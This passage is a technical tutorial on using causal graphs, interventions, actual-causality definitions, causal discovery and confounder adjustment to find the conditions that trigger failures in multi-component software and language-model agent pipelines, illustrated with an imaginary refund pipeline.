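# Causal methods for finding the conditions that make multi-component AI systems fail

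## What it means for a condition to trigger a failure

Causal testing uses models of cause and effect and deliberate changes to a system's inputs to find out when and why the system fails. Researchers apply it to conventional software, driving systems and, more recently, teams of language-model agents. All of these are made of components, which are parts with their own inputs and outputs, such as a search module, a language model with one job, a program the model can call, or a car's perception module. Such a system may run well for weeks and then fail only on a certain kind of input, under a certain setting, or after a certain message between two components.

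Ordinary test data are a poor guide to the conditions that trigger failures. In *Applications of Causality in Software Testing*, a review of 27 studies, Ma and Eisty (2026) explain that testers tend to rely on signals in logs and test results that correlate with failure, and that hidden common causes or interacting components can distort those signals. Most of the studies use causal reasoning after the tests have run, to interpret results or to debug, and fewer use it to decide which tests to run.

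### A pipeline that sometimes pays the wrong refund

An imaginary customer-support pipeline has four components. The reader converts a customer's message and the attached invoice into plain text. The retriever looks up the order and the relevant passages of the refund policy. The planner, a language model, uses this information to decide whether to pay and how much. The refund tool makes the payment. Company policy allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, so a single date can determine whether a refund is due. The pipeline fails when it pays a different amount from the one the policy prescribes, which we call a "wrong refund". More generally, a failure is any outcome that a stated test, threshold or judge marks as unacceptable.

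The tester suspects three features of a request: whether the account is business or consumer, whether the invoice is a scan or a text file, and whether the message gives one delivery date or two that conflict ("it came on the 3rd" at the top, "delivered on the 13th" further down). When the dates conflict, the planner usually checks them against the invoice. The date comes through intact from a text file, but the reader often garbles it on a scan. The planner then picks one of the customer's two dates when it should ask the customer which is correct.

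Conflicting dates are therefore a trigger, which is a condition on inputs, settings or messages that raises the probability of failure when someone sets it deliberately. The fault is the defect inside a component that the trigger activates, in this case the planner's tendency to pick a date when nothing settles which one is right. The company can't stop customers from sending conflicting dates, but a planner that asked them which date was right would pay the correct sums. In conventional software, a programmer can often point to the faulty line. The planner is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training and no written specification fixes its output, so its fault may be visible only as a tendency over many runs.

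A condition can correlate with a failure without being a trigger or a fault. Suppose wrong refunds are more common after messages with a company signature block. Business customers use these blocks, and they also send more scans and more conflicting dates. The mail server strips the block before the reader runs, so adding or deleting one has no effect on the refund.

A tester investigating wrong refunds may want to know which conditions cause them in general, which component carries the failure, in the sense that repairing it would stop the failure, or which step caused the wrong refund in a particular run. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, explains that philosophers separate general claims of type causality, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from particular claims of actual causality, such as "his smoking gave David cancer last year". The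 question about components is closest to the queries about direct and indirect effects in Pearl (2009), *Causal inference in statistics*, which concern the route by which a cause reaches its outcome. The answers to the three questions can easily differ. For example, conflicting dates may cause most wrong refunds, while the one in a particular run came from an expired policy in the retriever's index.

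### Seeing a condition and setting it

A tester wants to know "What input causes the system to fail?", but tools that learn from past test results tend to find what is "more correlated to failure" (Giamattei, Pietrantuono and Russo, *Reasoning-Based Software Testing*, 2023). Stating the difference exactly requires a model of how the data come about.

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows say which variables directly influence which others. For the pipeline, let A = 1 stand for a business account, S = 1 for a scanned invoice, D = 1 for conflicting dates and F = 1 for a wrong refund. Arrows run from A to S and from A to D, because business customers send more of both, and from S and D to F. No arrow runs from A straight to F, which amounts to a claim that the account type affects the refund only through what the customer sends. A structural causal model adds to the graph a function and a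 noise term that produce each variable from its direct causes:

$$A = f_A(U_A), \quad S = f_S(A, U_S), \quad D = f_D(A, U_D), \quad F = f_F(S, D, U_F)$$

The noise terms U represent everything the model leaves out, and in this example they are independent of one another. U<sub>F</sub> includes the randomness in a language model's choice of words. All four components are inside the function f<sub>F</sub>, which a more detailed model would split up. The equals signs work like assignments in a computer program, so the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse.

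An intervention, written do(S = 1), sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. In the model, it replaces the equation for S with the constant S = 1 and leaves the other three equations unchanged. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines the probability of y after an intervention as the probability of y in the altered model M<sub>x</sub>, written P<sub>M</sub>(y | do(x)) = P<sub>M<sub>x</sub></sub>(y). In the test laboratory, do(S = 1) means taking a request and replacing its invoice with a scan of the same document. The account type no longer affects the format, so the arrow from A to S disappears.

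Now some numbers, as imaginary as the pipeline. Half of all requests come from each type of account.

| Account type | Invoices that are scans | Messages with conflicting dates | Wrong refunds, text file | Wrong refunds, scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 10% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Business | 90% | 50% | 7% | 17% |

A tester who reads the logs compares requests that happened to contain a scan with requests that did not. A tester who intervenes compares the same mix of requests with scans and without. In symbols:

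$$P(F{=}1 \mid S{=}s) = \sum_a P(F{=}1 \mid S{=}s, A{=}a)\,P(A{=}a \mid S{=}s)$$

$$P(F{=}1 \mid do(S{=}s)) = \sum_a P(F{=}1 \mid S{=}s, A{=}a)\,P(A{=}a)$$

The failure rates in the logs and under intervention average the same rates for each account type, but with different weights. In the logs, 90% of requests with scans come from business accounts, so their failure rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 17% = 15.8%. Only 10% of requests with text files come from business accounts, and their failure rate is 3.4%, which leaves a gap of 12.4 percentage points. Under intervention, each account type keeps its weight of one half, so the failure rate is 11% with scans and 5% without, a gap of 6 points. Scans do cause wrong refunds in this pipeline, but the gap in the logs is about twice the size of their effect.

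The account type is a confounder, a common cause of the suspected trigger and the failure that makes them correlate even where neither causes the other. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains about the smallest possible example. A hidden variable U equals 1 with probability p, and X and Y both copy it. If we observe X = 1, we know that Y = 1, but if we set X to 1 ourselves, we learn nothing about U, and the probability that Y = 1 is still p.

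Giamattei and colleagues write the inequality between the two probabilities as if it always held, but Pearl shows that they are equal if the outcome depends only on X and on noise that is independent of X. When the tester knows the confounders and has measured them, the second formula above can give the effect from the logs, provided the causal graph is right.

Random assignment makes the two probabilities equal by design. The tester draws requests from ordinary traffic and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether the pipeline receives the invoice as a scan or as a text file. The coin toss is independent of the account type, so P(A = a | S = s) = P(A = a). The weights in the first formula therefore equal those in the second, and the two formulas give the same result. The same holds for every other feature of the requests, including those nobody recorded, which is the main advantage of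 randomizing over adjusting for a list of known confounders. In a small sample the two groups will still differ somewhat by chance, but more runs shrink that difference.

The gap of 6 points is the average effect of scans over all requests, E[F | do(S = 1)] − E[F | do(S = 0)]. (Some testers prefer the ratio, here 11/5 = 2.2.) An average can hide large differences between subgroups. The effect within a subgroup is the same difference calculated only for requests with a given feature, using probabilities of the form P(F | do(S = s), A = a). Scans add 2 points for consumer accounts and 10 for business accounts. The effect varies even more with whether the message contains conflicting dates. In the numbers behind the table, the 70% of requests without conflicting dates lead to a wrong refund 2% of the time with either kind of invoice, so scans have no effect there. For the other 30%, the rate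 is 12% with a text file and 32% with a scan, an increase of 20 points.

The intervention should not be able to change the feature that defines a subgroup. For example, grouping requests by whether the planner consulted the invoice would be misleading, because a garbled scan may change what the planner consults.

### The cause in a single run

These averages don't identify what caused Tuesday's failure. Suppose the log of that run shows two errors: the reader misread the delivery date (R = 1), and the retriever returned last year's refund policy (O = 1). Either error was enough to produce the wrong refund, so F = max(R, O). Under the usual legal test, an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Neither error passes this test, because if either one had been corrected, the other would still have made the refund wrong.

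Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, offer a definition that copes with such cases. A set of events X = x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and a given run, if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome both occurred.
2. The outcome depends on X under some contingency. That is, there is another value x′ for X, and some setting w′ of other variables W, with which the outcome would not have happened. With X back at x, the outcome must persist when any part of W takes its values from w′, even if any of the remaining variables are held at their actual values.
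3. The set is minimal, so that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

For the misread date, the contingency is that the retriever returns the current policy (O = 0). The refund is then wrong if the reader misreads the date and right otherwise, so R = 1 is an actual cause. By the same argument, O = 1 is also an actual cause. The minimality condition rules out causes with irrelevant parts, such as "the reader misread the date and the customer wrote in the morning".

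Halpern later modified the definition, tightening the second condition so that a contingency can only hold other variables at their actual values. The retriever did return the old policy, so O = 0 is not allowed, and neither error alone counts as a cause. The two errors together do, and each is part of a cause. Both versions give the same list of repairs, but the modified one also shows that fixing only one component would not have prevented this failure. If both errors had been necessary for the failure, each would have been a cause under every version of the definition, and fixing either component would have been enough.

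Whether an error counts as a cause also depends on how much of the run the model includes. Suppose the planner went wrong because of the misread date alone and never reached the policy passage, though it would have used the passage if the date had been right. Once the model has variables for which error the planner acted on, the reader's error is a cause under every version and the retriever's error is not. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models can give different answers about whether one event caused another, and they count this in favour of their definition because it moves the argument to which model represents the situation better. For the tester, it is mostly a reason to log what each component did with its inputs, since a log with only the two errors and the final payment would not show whether the planner acted on the date alone.

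### Why several components make the search hard

A tester can try all eight combinations of three yes-or-no conditions, but twenty such conditions give more than a million combinations. Giamattei and colleagues described each test of a simulated driving system by sixteen variables, such as road type and weather. Even if each variable had only two values, there would be 65,536 scenarios. Judging from their timings, one scenario took about seven minutes to run, so running them all would take more than ten months.

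Changing one condition at a time takes fewer tests, but it misses conditions that matter only in combination with others. Suppose a system fails only when a message contains both a scan and inconsistent dates. A tester who swapped text files for scans only in messages with consistent dates would conclude that scans are harmless. *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in systems where several language-model agents write code together. In 78.8% of cases, the choice of programming language, which the agents make as they work, affected the correctness of the final code only in combination with other changes.

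An early component's mistake can also surface several steps later, in another component's output. Lyu and colleagues drew 100 failed runs at random from MetaGPT, a system whose agents play roles such as product manager and pass documents down the line, and traced each failure by hand. In 83 of them the cause was a flawed intermediate output, and correcting that output by hand fixed 78 of the 83. Because the sample contains only failures, we cannot tell from it how many flawed outputs did no damage. Some surely do none, since a later agent may correct an earlier error. This makes test results harder to interpret. If a tester puts a wrong date in the reader's output and the refund doesn't change, the date may have been irrelevant, or the planner may have recovered the right one from the order record and might fail to do so next time.

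Finally, runs cost money, and one run per condition is not enough when the planner's output varies by chance. For scans in consumer accounts, distinguishing a 3% failure rate from a 5% rate takes about 1,500 runs with scans and 1,500 without, by a standard calculation that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference. Lyu and colleagues put the use of a single multi-agent run at up to 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that language model providers bill for. At that rate, one comparison in one subgroup would use up to 30 million tokens.

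## Choosing the variables and drawing the causal graph

Runs are expensive, so a tester cannot try every condition, and the choice of variables largely determines what the tests can find. If the tester leaves out a condition, the tests cannot identify it as a trigger, and it may confound the effects of the conditions the tester included. After choosing the variables, the tester decides which arrows to draw between them.

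### From components to variables

The variables of a multi-component system are of five kinds, and the refund pipeline has examples of each.

| Kind of variable | Example | How a tester sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Input feature | Whether the invoice is a scan | Replace the invoice with a scan of the same document |
| Setting | Number of policy passages the retriever returns | Change the configuration |
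| Intermediate output | Delivery date in the reader's text | Overwrite the date before the planner sees it |
| Environment | Version of the policy index | Restore an older index |
| Outcome | Wrong refund | Only measured |

Intermediate outputs are the hardest to turn into variables, since most of them are pages of text. Developers of multi-agent systems often disable a whole agent and look at how much worse the final result gets. Lyu and colleagues object that this lumps together the effects of different parts of the agent's output, which serve different functions. Disabling the reader in the refund pipeline, for example, removes the delivery date, the order number and the amount together. The pipeline would then issue more wrong refunds, but the tester wouldn't know which of the three the planner had needed. Lyu and colleagues instead split the documents that MetaGPT's agents pass along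 into 12 features, such as the programming language, the implementation approach and the list of required packages.

A variable can also be ambiguous because different edits give it the same value. Suppose the tester records only whether the reader's text contains an error (E = 1). A misread delivery date leads to a wrong refund 30% of the time, and a misread postcode 2% of the time. Then do(E = 1) has no definite effect, because either edit would set E to 1. If a quarter of the errors in the logs concern dates and the rest concern postcodes, 9% of requests with an error fail. After an update that prevents most of the misread postcodes, half of the remaining errors might concern dates. The failure rate would then be 16%, although neither kind of error has become more likely to cause a wrong refund.

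A well-known example from medicine is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. They assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), some experiments found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which is harmful, with HDL, which is protective, and a diet can raise the total through either one. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) calls this an "ambiguous intervention", a term from Spirtes and Scheines. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives a numerical version in which the same value of total cholesterol would have to give both a 0.9 and a 0.1 probability of heart disease. There may even be no correct graph. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025)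 describes a case where total cholesterol and heart disease correlate, so the graph needs an arrow between them, but an arrow in either direction gives wrong predictions for the interventions considered.

The obvious remedy is to split the variable, here into date errors and postcode errors. Some variables, such as "the message is confusing", would need endless splitting. For those, the tester can always use the same procedure to make the edit. If the procedure is to insert an error drawn at random from last month's logs, do(E = 1) has a well-defined effect, but only for last month's mix of errors.

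A variable can be too coarse or finer than it needs to be. *Causal AI-based Root Cause Identification* (2025), in which Jha, Rahane and colleagues describe an IBM product they build, gives the example of a shop whose catalogue service runs as three identical copies. One request failed at the catalogue and another succeeded because it went to a different copy, so a single variable for the health of the service would be too coarse. Jha and colleagues also point out that if engineers can restart a payment subsystem only as a whole, they may as well treat it as one component. A tester could likewise treat the planner as one component, since nobody is going to repair its individual weights by hand.

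### Where the arrows come from

The easiest way to find arrows is to read them from the system's design. The planner receives the reader's text and the retriever's passages, so arrows run from both to the planner's decision. Lyu and colleagues draw their graph this way, using the order in which agents pass on their work. For conventional code, a program dependence graph has an arrow from one statement to another if the second uses a value the first computed, or runs only if the first takes a certain branch. Ma and Eisty describe studies that treat these dependences as an approximation of causal order. This method can't find the arrows inside a learned component, because the code shows only a single call to the model, not how the model uses the text.

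An arrow means that one variable may directly influence another, by any amount including zero, while a missing arrow means that it has no direct influence. If the planner receives the customer's name but never uses it, an unnecessary arrow from the name to the planner does little harm beyond a few wasted tests. Wrongly leaving out an arrow can make every later calculation wrong. The system's design is a good guide to which arrows to include but weak grounds for leaving any out, because components also influence one another in ways nobody designed.

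Jha and colleagues describe a failure that spread through a shared database. Two or more processes in an application server blocked each other (a deadlock), and the server responded by opening database connections until all 70 were in use, as the database's logs confirmed. A request then failed because no connection was free, and other services that needed the database began to fail too. The recorded path of the request ended at the database, which would lead many engineers to enlarge the database even though the problem began in the application server. Because failures can spread this way, *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of language-model agents that diagnose faults in cloud software, draws arrows for shared physical resources as well as for calls between services. Even the calls are hard to list, because dependencies between services change while the system runs and often appear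 in no configuration file, as *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) notes.

The refund pipeline could have at least three hidden connections:

- Shared cache: if the retriever stores recent results and reuses them for similar queries, one customer's query can determine which passage the next customer's request receives. The arrow then runs from one request to another, so the runs are no longer independent.
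- Shared prompt: if the reader and the planner both receive the same company instructions, an edit to those instructions changes both. Their errors may rise in the same week without either causing the other. Instructions that stay the same throughout the logs cannot produce such a correlation.
- Shared model weights: if the reader and the planner run on the same language model, they may have the same weaknesses even when the model never changes. Both might take 03/04 for 4 March when the customer meant 3 April, so their errors would fall on the same requests. The variable to add is the date format, which is a common cause of both errors.

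People who run the system are worth asking because they often know about such connections, though they are more likely to remember routes that have already caused trouble. Giamattei and colleagues recommend checking an expert's arrows against data and revising the ones the data do not support. Data can also be used to check whether an arrow is missing. If the graph has no arrow from account type to wrong refunds, business and consumer requests with the same invoice format and the same kind of dates should fail equally often. If they don't, the graph lacks an arrow or a variable.

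### Feedback loops

Suppose the planner can send the retriever another query when the first passage doesn't give it enough information. Then the query influences the passage, the passage influences the planner's notes, and the notes influence the query. A structural causal model of the kind introduced above doesn't allow this cycle, because it computes each variable from its direct causes and so needs an order in which causes come first.

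One remedy is to unroll the loop, giving every variable a separate copy for each round:

$$Q_1 \to T_1 \to N_1 \to Q_2 \to T_2 \to N_2 \to F$$

Here Q is the query, T the retrieved text and N the planner's notes. A full graph would also have arrows that skip steps, such as one from N<sub>1</sub> to N<sub>2</sub>. Unrolling keeps the whole history, but the graph grows with every round and the later rounds have little data. If one request in fifty reaches a fourth round, 10,000 logged requests give only 200 values of Q<sub>4</sub>, all from unusually difficult requests. Pooling the rounds would give more data, but it requires the planner to behave the same way in every round, which is doubtful for a language model whose input gets longer each time.

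The other remedy is to keep only the last value of each variable, as Lyu and colleagues do. The graph stays small and every run has the same variables, but the order of events is lost. For example, suppose the first search returns last year's policy with its 60-day limit, and the planner writes "60 days" in its notes. The second search returns the current policy, but the planner still issues the refund based on its notes. The final values are a correct passage and a wrong refund, so the retriever appears not to have caused the failure. In the unrolled graph, a tester could replace T<sub>1</sub> with the current policy and see that the refund is then correct.

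### Learning the graph from logs

When the design is unknown or incomplete, an algorithm can try to work out the graph from recorded data, which is known as causal discovery. Ma and Eisty list eight of their 27 studies as doing this. The best-known method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. As *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) describes it, PC starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line whenever it finds other variables that make the pair independent. Applied to account type (A), scans (S), conflicting dates (D) and wrong refunds (F), with the numbers given earlier and unlimited data, it works as follows:

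1. It draws all six possible lines.
2. It tests every pair on its own. All six pairs are correlated, so every line stays. For example, 46% of requests with scans contain conflicting dates, against 14% of the others, because business customers send more of both.
3. It tests each pair again while holding one other variable fixed. Among accounts of the same type, scans and conflicting dates are independent, so it deletes the line between S and D.
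4. It holds two variables fixed. Among requests with the same invoice format and the same kind of dates, the account type makes no difference to the failure rate, so it deletes the line between A and F.
5. It looks for directions. S and D each have a line to F but none to each other, and they became independent without F being held fixed. This is possible only if both arrows point into F, since otherwise S and D would be correlated through F.

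The result is S → F ← D, with undirected lines from A to S and from A to D. Three graphs fit it: the account type may influence both S and D, or there may be a chain S → A → D or D → A → S. The tester cannot distinguish these graphs from logs alone, however many there are, but can rule out both chains because customers opened their accounts before they sent their invoices.

The conclusion depends on three assumptions. The Markov assumption is that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not influence. Faithfulness is the converse, that the data contain only the independences the graph implies. PC also assumes that no hidden variable is a common cause of two recorded ones.

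The last assumption matters if, for example, the account type is missing from the logs. Scans and conflicting dates would still be correlated, and conditioning on the remaining data would not remove the correlation. PC would keep all three lines among S, D and F and find no directions. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden common causes, but *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) notes that its output has directions for only some of the lines.

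*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists three ways in which faithfulness fails: effects that cancel along different paths, either-but-not-both interactions, and deterministic relations. Interactions are a serious problem for anyone looking for triggers. Suppose a refund goes wrong when the customer's message and the policy passage are in different languages, and that half of each are in German and half in English, independently of one another. Failures are then exactly as common with German messages as with English ones, and likewise with passages. PC therefore deletes both lines to F in its second step, before it tests the two languages together.

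With limited data, PC can also miss weak effects. By a rough calculation, with 1,000 logged requests it would have about an even chance of missing the link between scans and wrong refunds among accounts of the same type, and a single miss is enough for PC to delete the line between them. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) gives a simulated example in which one variable has a total effect of 0.04 on another, and PC usually finds the two independent even with 10,000 samples. The resulting graph is wrong but has no internal conflicts to warn a user, though variants of PC that run an additional test would detect a problem in this example.

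### Deterministic components

Many components always give the same output for the same input. For example, when a retriever searches a fixed index, the retrieved text T is a function of the query Q, T = g(Q). Suppose the queries "refund period" and "return window" both fetch the current policy, while "money back" fetches last year's. The planner pays the wrong amount in 5% of cases when it receives the current policy and in 40% when it receives the old one. The true graph is the chain Q → T → F, where F is whether the planner pays the wrong amount.

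PC tests whether the text and the failure are independent once the query is fixed. Among the "money back" requests the text is always last year's policy, so there is nothing to compare it with. In symbols, whenever a query q and a text t occur together,

$$P(F \mid Q = q,\; T = t) = P(F \mid Q = q).$$

The test finds independence, so PC deletes the line between T and F although the arrow is real. It also deletes the line between Q and F, because the query affects the refund only through the text. The graph then shows no cause for wrong refunds. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) works through the same chain and reaches the same result. If the planner also reads the query and responds to its wording, PC keeps the line between Q and F. A tester would then conclude that customers' wording matters and the policy text does not, and might rewrite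 queries when the index needs correcting.

*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes earlier attempts to adapt discovery algorithms to this case by removing the determined variables or adding tests to detect them. It notes that these methods still leave several possible graphs and do not allow for hidden common causes. Removing T would also not help a tester who wants to know whether the retrieved text causes failures. When the problem is near-duplicate variables, such as a dozen measurements of the same server's load, it makes more sense to merge them. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that faithfulness can fail within a group of such variables and still hold between groups.

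In a test laboratory, the tester can break the fixed link between query and policy directly, by keeping the query "money back" and giving the planner the current policy, a combination that never occurs in the logs. If the failure rate drops from 40% to 5%, the arrow from T to F is real.

### How many experiments are enough

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) works out how many such interventions it takes to determine a whole graph. In each experiment, the researcher chooses a set of variables, sets each of them at random and independently, and observes the rest. Randomizing X while observing Y shows whether X influences Y. If it doesn't, Y may still influence X, because randomizing X removes any effect Y has on it. Observing both shows whether they are connected but often leaves the direction open, and randomizing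 both gives no information about the pair. In the worst case, every pair therefore needs two experiments. Either one randomizes X but not Y and the other Y but not X, or one randomizes a single member of the pair and the other randomizes neither.

If each experiment randomizes only one variable, N variables require N − 1 experiments in the worst case (for N greater than 2). Randomizing many at once reduces this to log<sub>2</sub>(N) + 1, with the logarithm rounded down. For eight variables, the tester could randomize numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the first experiment, 1, 2, 5 and 6 in the second, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the third. Every pair is now split at least once. Variable 1 was randomized every time, however, so nothing has shown whether other variables influence it, and a fourth experiment with no interventions settles that. For 20 variables, the worst case is 5 experiments where one variable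 at a time would take 19. When a tester can randomize at most k variables at once, with k below N/2, the number is

$$\left(\frac{N}{k} - 1\right) + \frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k,$$

which gives 7 experiments for N = 16 and k = 4.

These numbers understate the testing required, because each experiment is a batch of runs large enough to reveal every independence without error, which for rare failures could mean thousands of runs. The result also assumes that there is no feedback, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the tester can set any variable. In practice, a tester knows many arrows from the design and needs experiments only for the doubtful pairs. The tester also doesn't need to randomize the wrong refund, since it comes last and cannot influence what came before.

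### Discovery on real software

Researchers usually test causal discovery in software on microservice applications, which consist of many small programs that call one another. In *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024) ran nine discovery algorithms on synthetic data with known graphs of 10 to 50 variables. They scored each result by F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. The best score was 0.54. On data from one generator, the PC algorithm scored 0.49 with 10 variables and 0.38 with 50. Ignoring the arrows' directions raised these scores to 0.65 and 0.47.

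Pham and colleagues then injected faults such as processor overload into three demonstration applications and compared 21 methods for identifying the faulty service. Many of these methods learn a graph with PC or a similar algorithm and rank the services by their position in it. Most of the methods that do this did little better than picking a service at random. For processor faults in Train Ticket, a booking system with 64 services, a method based on PC scored 0.07 out of 1, the same as random choice. BARO, which compares each measurement before and after the failure without using a graph, scored 0.90. These faults probably favor BARO, since an overloaded processor shows up most strongly in the faulty service's own measurements. The connection-pool failure described above would be a harder test, because the symptom appeared in a different component from the fault.

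Newer algorithms have improved only slightly on older ones. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained a neural network on synthetic causal models to produce a graph directly from a dataset. They compared it with 18 other methods on 14 datasets, three of them from a microservice benchmark called PetShop. Their network had the highest average F1, 0.53, against 0.52 for the best older method and 0.45 for PC. Hidden common causes are still very hard to detect. When the researchers hid a random 15% of the variables in each dataset, the best F1 for identifying pairs of variables with a hidden common cause was 0.09.

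The benchmarks also need care. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, reran 16 fault-finding methods on three public benchmarks and found that on several of the systems, a simple rule or a basic method shipped with the benchmark beat every published method. CIRCA could not complete its discovery step on a benchmark with more measurements than time points. For another application, 50 of the 125 data files contained a duplicated column name, and in 49 cases this made CIRCA return its candidates in input-column order, with no error message. The choice of variables also affected scores. For Train Ticket, one benchmark supplies a raw table with over a thousand columns and a reduced one with about two hundred, and BARO scored 0.26 on the raw table and 0.78 on the reduced one for the same failures.

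Most of these benchmarks record which service was at fault but not the path along which the failure spread, so they cannot show whether a method found the right graph or only the right service. *Beyond Fault Localization* reconstructs these paths for faults injected into Train Ticket, using the time and place of each injection, the measurements before and after it, and the known calls between services. The resulting reference graphs would miss any connection that left no abnormal measurement.

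## Deciding what the available data can establish

After drawing the causal graph, the tester can work out which effects the available data can establish. An effect is identifiable if the tester could compute it from the assumed graph and an unlimited amount of the available kind of data. Any two causal models that fit the graph and produce the same data must then also imply the same effect. If two such models imply different effects, more data of the same kind won't help, and the tester needs a different kind of data or another assumption.

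### Experiments, logs and mixtures of the two

Experiments need the fewest assumptions. If the tester sets an input at random, or runs the same requests with each of its values, the tester can identify the input's average effect without a causal graph. Clark, Prifling and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software*, used such an experiment to test Covasim, a simulator of COVID-19 epidemics that has informed policy in several countries. They ran it 30 times with vaccines for everyone and 30 times with priority for the elderly, keeping the other inputs the same. Prioritizing the elderly should have reduced the number of people vaccinated, but the number rose by about 483,500 in a simulated population of 50,000. The developers confirmed that they had fixed the bug in the next version.

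This approach needs many runs. To measure one effect in each of Covasim's 156 locations, with 30 runs per setting, Clark and colleagues needed 9,360 runs of one to two minutes each. Collecting logs of ordinary use takes almost no extra computing time by comparison, and analysts can use the same log to answer many questions. However, each answer depends on the causal graph being correct.

A live system can also produce a mixture of the two if it makes some of its choices at random and logs the probabilities. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) used this approach in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* to study the system that places ads on the Bing search engine. They wanted to predict the consequences of changes to the system, so that people or algorithms could choose the changes that would have improved its performance.

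The refund pipeline could do the same with the number of policy passages its retriever returns. Suppose it returns three passages with probability 0.9 and six with probability 0.1. Of 10,000 runs, 9,000 had three passages and 720 of those failed, while 1,000 had six and 50 of those failed. The tester wants to predict the failure rate if the retriever chose each number half the time. If p(k) is the logged probability of k passages and q(k) the new one, the estimate is

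$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(k_i)}{p(k_i)}\,F_i.$$

Each failure with three passages gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, and each failure with six gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted failures add up to 400 + 250 = 650, so the predicted failure rate is 6.5%. The calculation requires no theory of why runs fail, and the probabilities can depend on the request, as long as the system logs them. But it cannot predict the failure rate with twelve passages, because the retriever never returned that many. The large weights also make the estimate more sensitive to chance. Ten more failures among the runs with six passages would add 50 to the weighted total.

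### Adjusting for a confounder in the logs

Suppose business customers now have special refund terms, which the planner often misapplies. The tester has logs of 2,000 runs in which the customer's dates agree, and wants to know whether scans cause wrong refunds in such runs.

| Account type | Runs with a scan | Wrong refunds | Runs with a text file | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
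| Consumer | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 170 (17%) | 1,000 | 80 (8%) |

Overall, runs with scans fail about twice as often, but within each account type the format makes no difference. Each type accounts for half the runs, so the adjusted failure rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5% for both scans and text files. Scans do not trigger failures in these requests. Their overall failure rate is higher only because most of them come from business customers, whose runs fail more often in either format.

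This is the formula from the first section that weights each account type by its share of all requests. Statisticians call it back-door adjustment. A back-door path is any path between the suspected trigger and the failure that begins with an arrow into the trigger, such as S ← A → F. Clark and colleagues set out the criterion for choosing a set of variables Z to adjust for:

1. No variable in Z is an effect of the trigger, direct or indirect.
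2. Z blocks every back-door path.

A variable in Z blocks a path if it is in the middle of a chain (i → k → j) or is a common cause (i ← k → j). A collider, where two arrows meet (i → k ← j), blocks the path unless the analysis adjusts for it or for one of its effects.

Adjusting for an effect of the trigger can hide the trigger's role in the failure. For example, if scans cause failures only by garbling dates, they would seem harmless among runs with equally garbled dates.

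The data alone can't show which variables to adjust for. *Causal inference is not (just) a statistical problem* gives four datasets in which the unadjusted effect estimate is 1.00 and the correlation between the exposure and a third variable is 0.70. Adjusting for that variable changes the estimate to 0.55, 0.50, 0.00 or 0.88, depending on the dataset, and only background knowledge can show whether the adjusted or the unadjusted figure is right. A common rule of thumb, to adjust for a variable if doing so changes the estimate by more than 10%, would lead an analyst to adjust in all four cases.

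Programmers have the same problem when they search for a faulty line of code. Many tools score each statement by how strongly its execution correlates with failed tests, so a correct statement may look suspicious because a faulty one determines whether it runs. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010), in *Causal inference for statistical fault localization*, applied the back-door criterion to program dependence graphs to decide what to adjust for. In outline, they fit a linear model for each statement,

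$$Y = \alpha + \tau T + \beta C,$$

where Y = 1 if the test fails, T = 1 if it executes the statement, and C = 1 if it reaches the branch that decides whether the statement runs. The coefficient τ is the estimated effect of executing the statement. Baah and colleagues report that this model located faults significantly better.

*Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2021) gives an example from Google's Closure Compiler. A programmer had written < in a condition where ≤ was correct, so for some inputs the program skipped the lines that mark an error's position. Two of 6,050 tests failed. Two standard correlation scores ranked the faulty condition 17th, tied with 23 other variables and conditions. The researchers' own method, UniVal, predicts how each run would have turned out with other values of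 a variable, and adjusts for confounders. It ranked the faulty condition fifth overall and first among conditions. When the researchers stopped adjusting for the faulty condition in scoring a harmless one that it controls, the harmless condition rose from 18th to 14th, and the faulty one fell to 16th. Two failed tests are very little evidence, but UniVal also outperformed the methods they compared it with on 800 program versions with real faults.

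### When the logs leave out the confounder

Suppose customers with complicated orders tend to send scans, and the planner makes more mistakes on complicated orders. If the logs don't record how complicated an order is, the tester can't adjust for it.

Front-door adjustment may still work if the logs contain an intermediate variable that carries the whole effect. Let M = 1 if the reader garbles the date. The method has three conditions:

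- Scans affect the refund only by garbling the date.
- No unrecorded variable influences both the invoice format and garbling.
- Any common cause of garbling and wrong refunds acts on garbling only through the invoice format.

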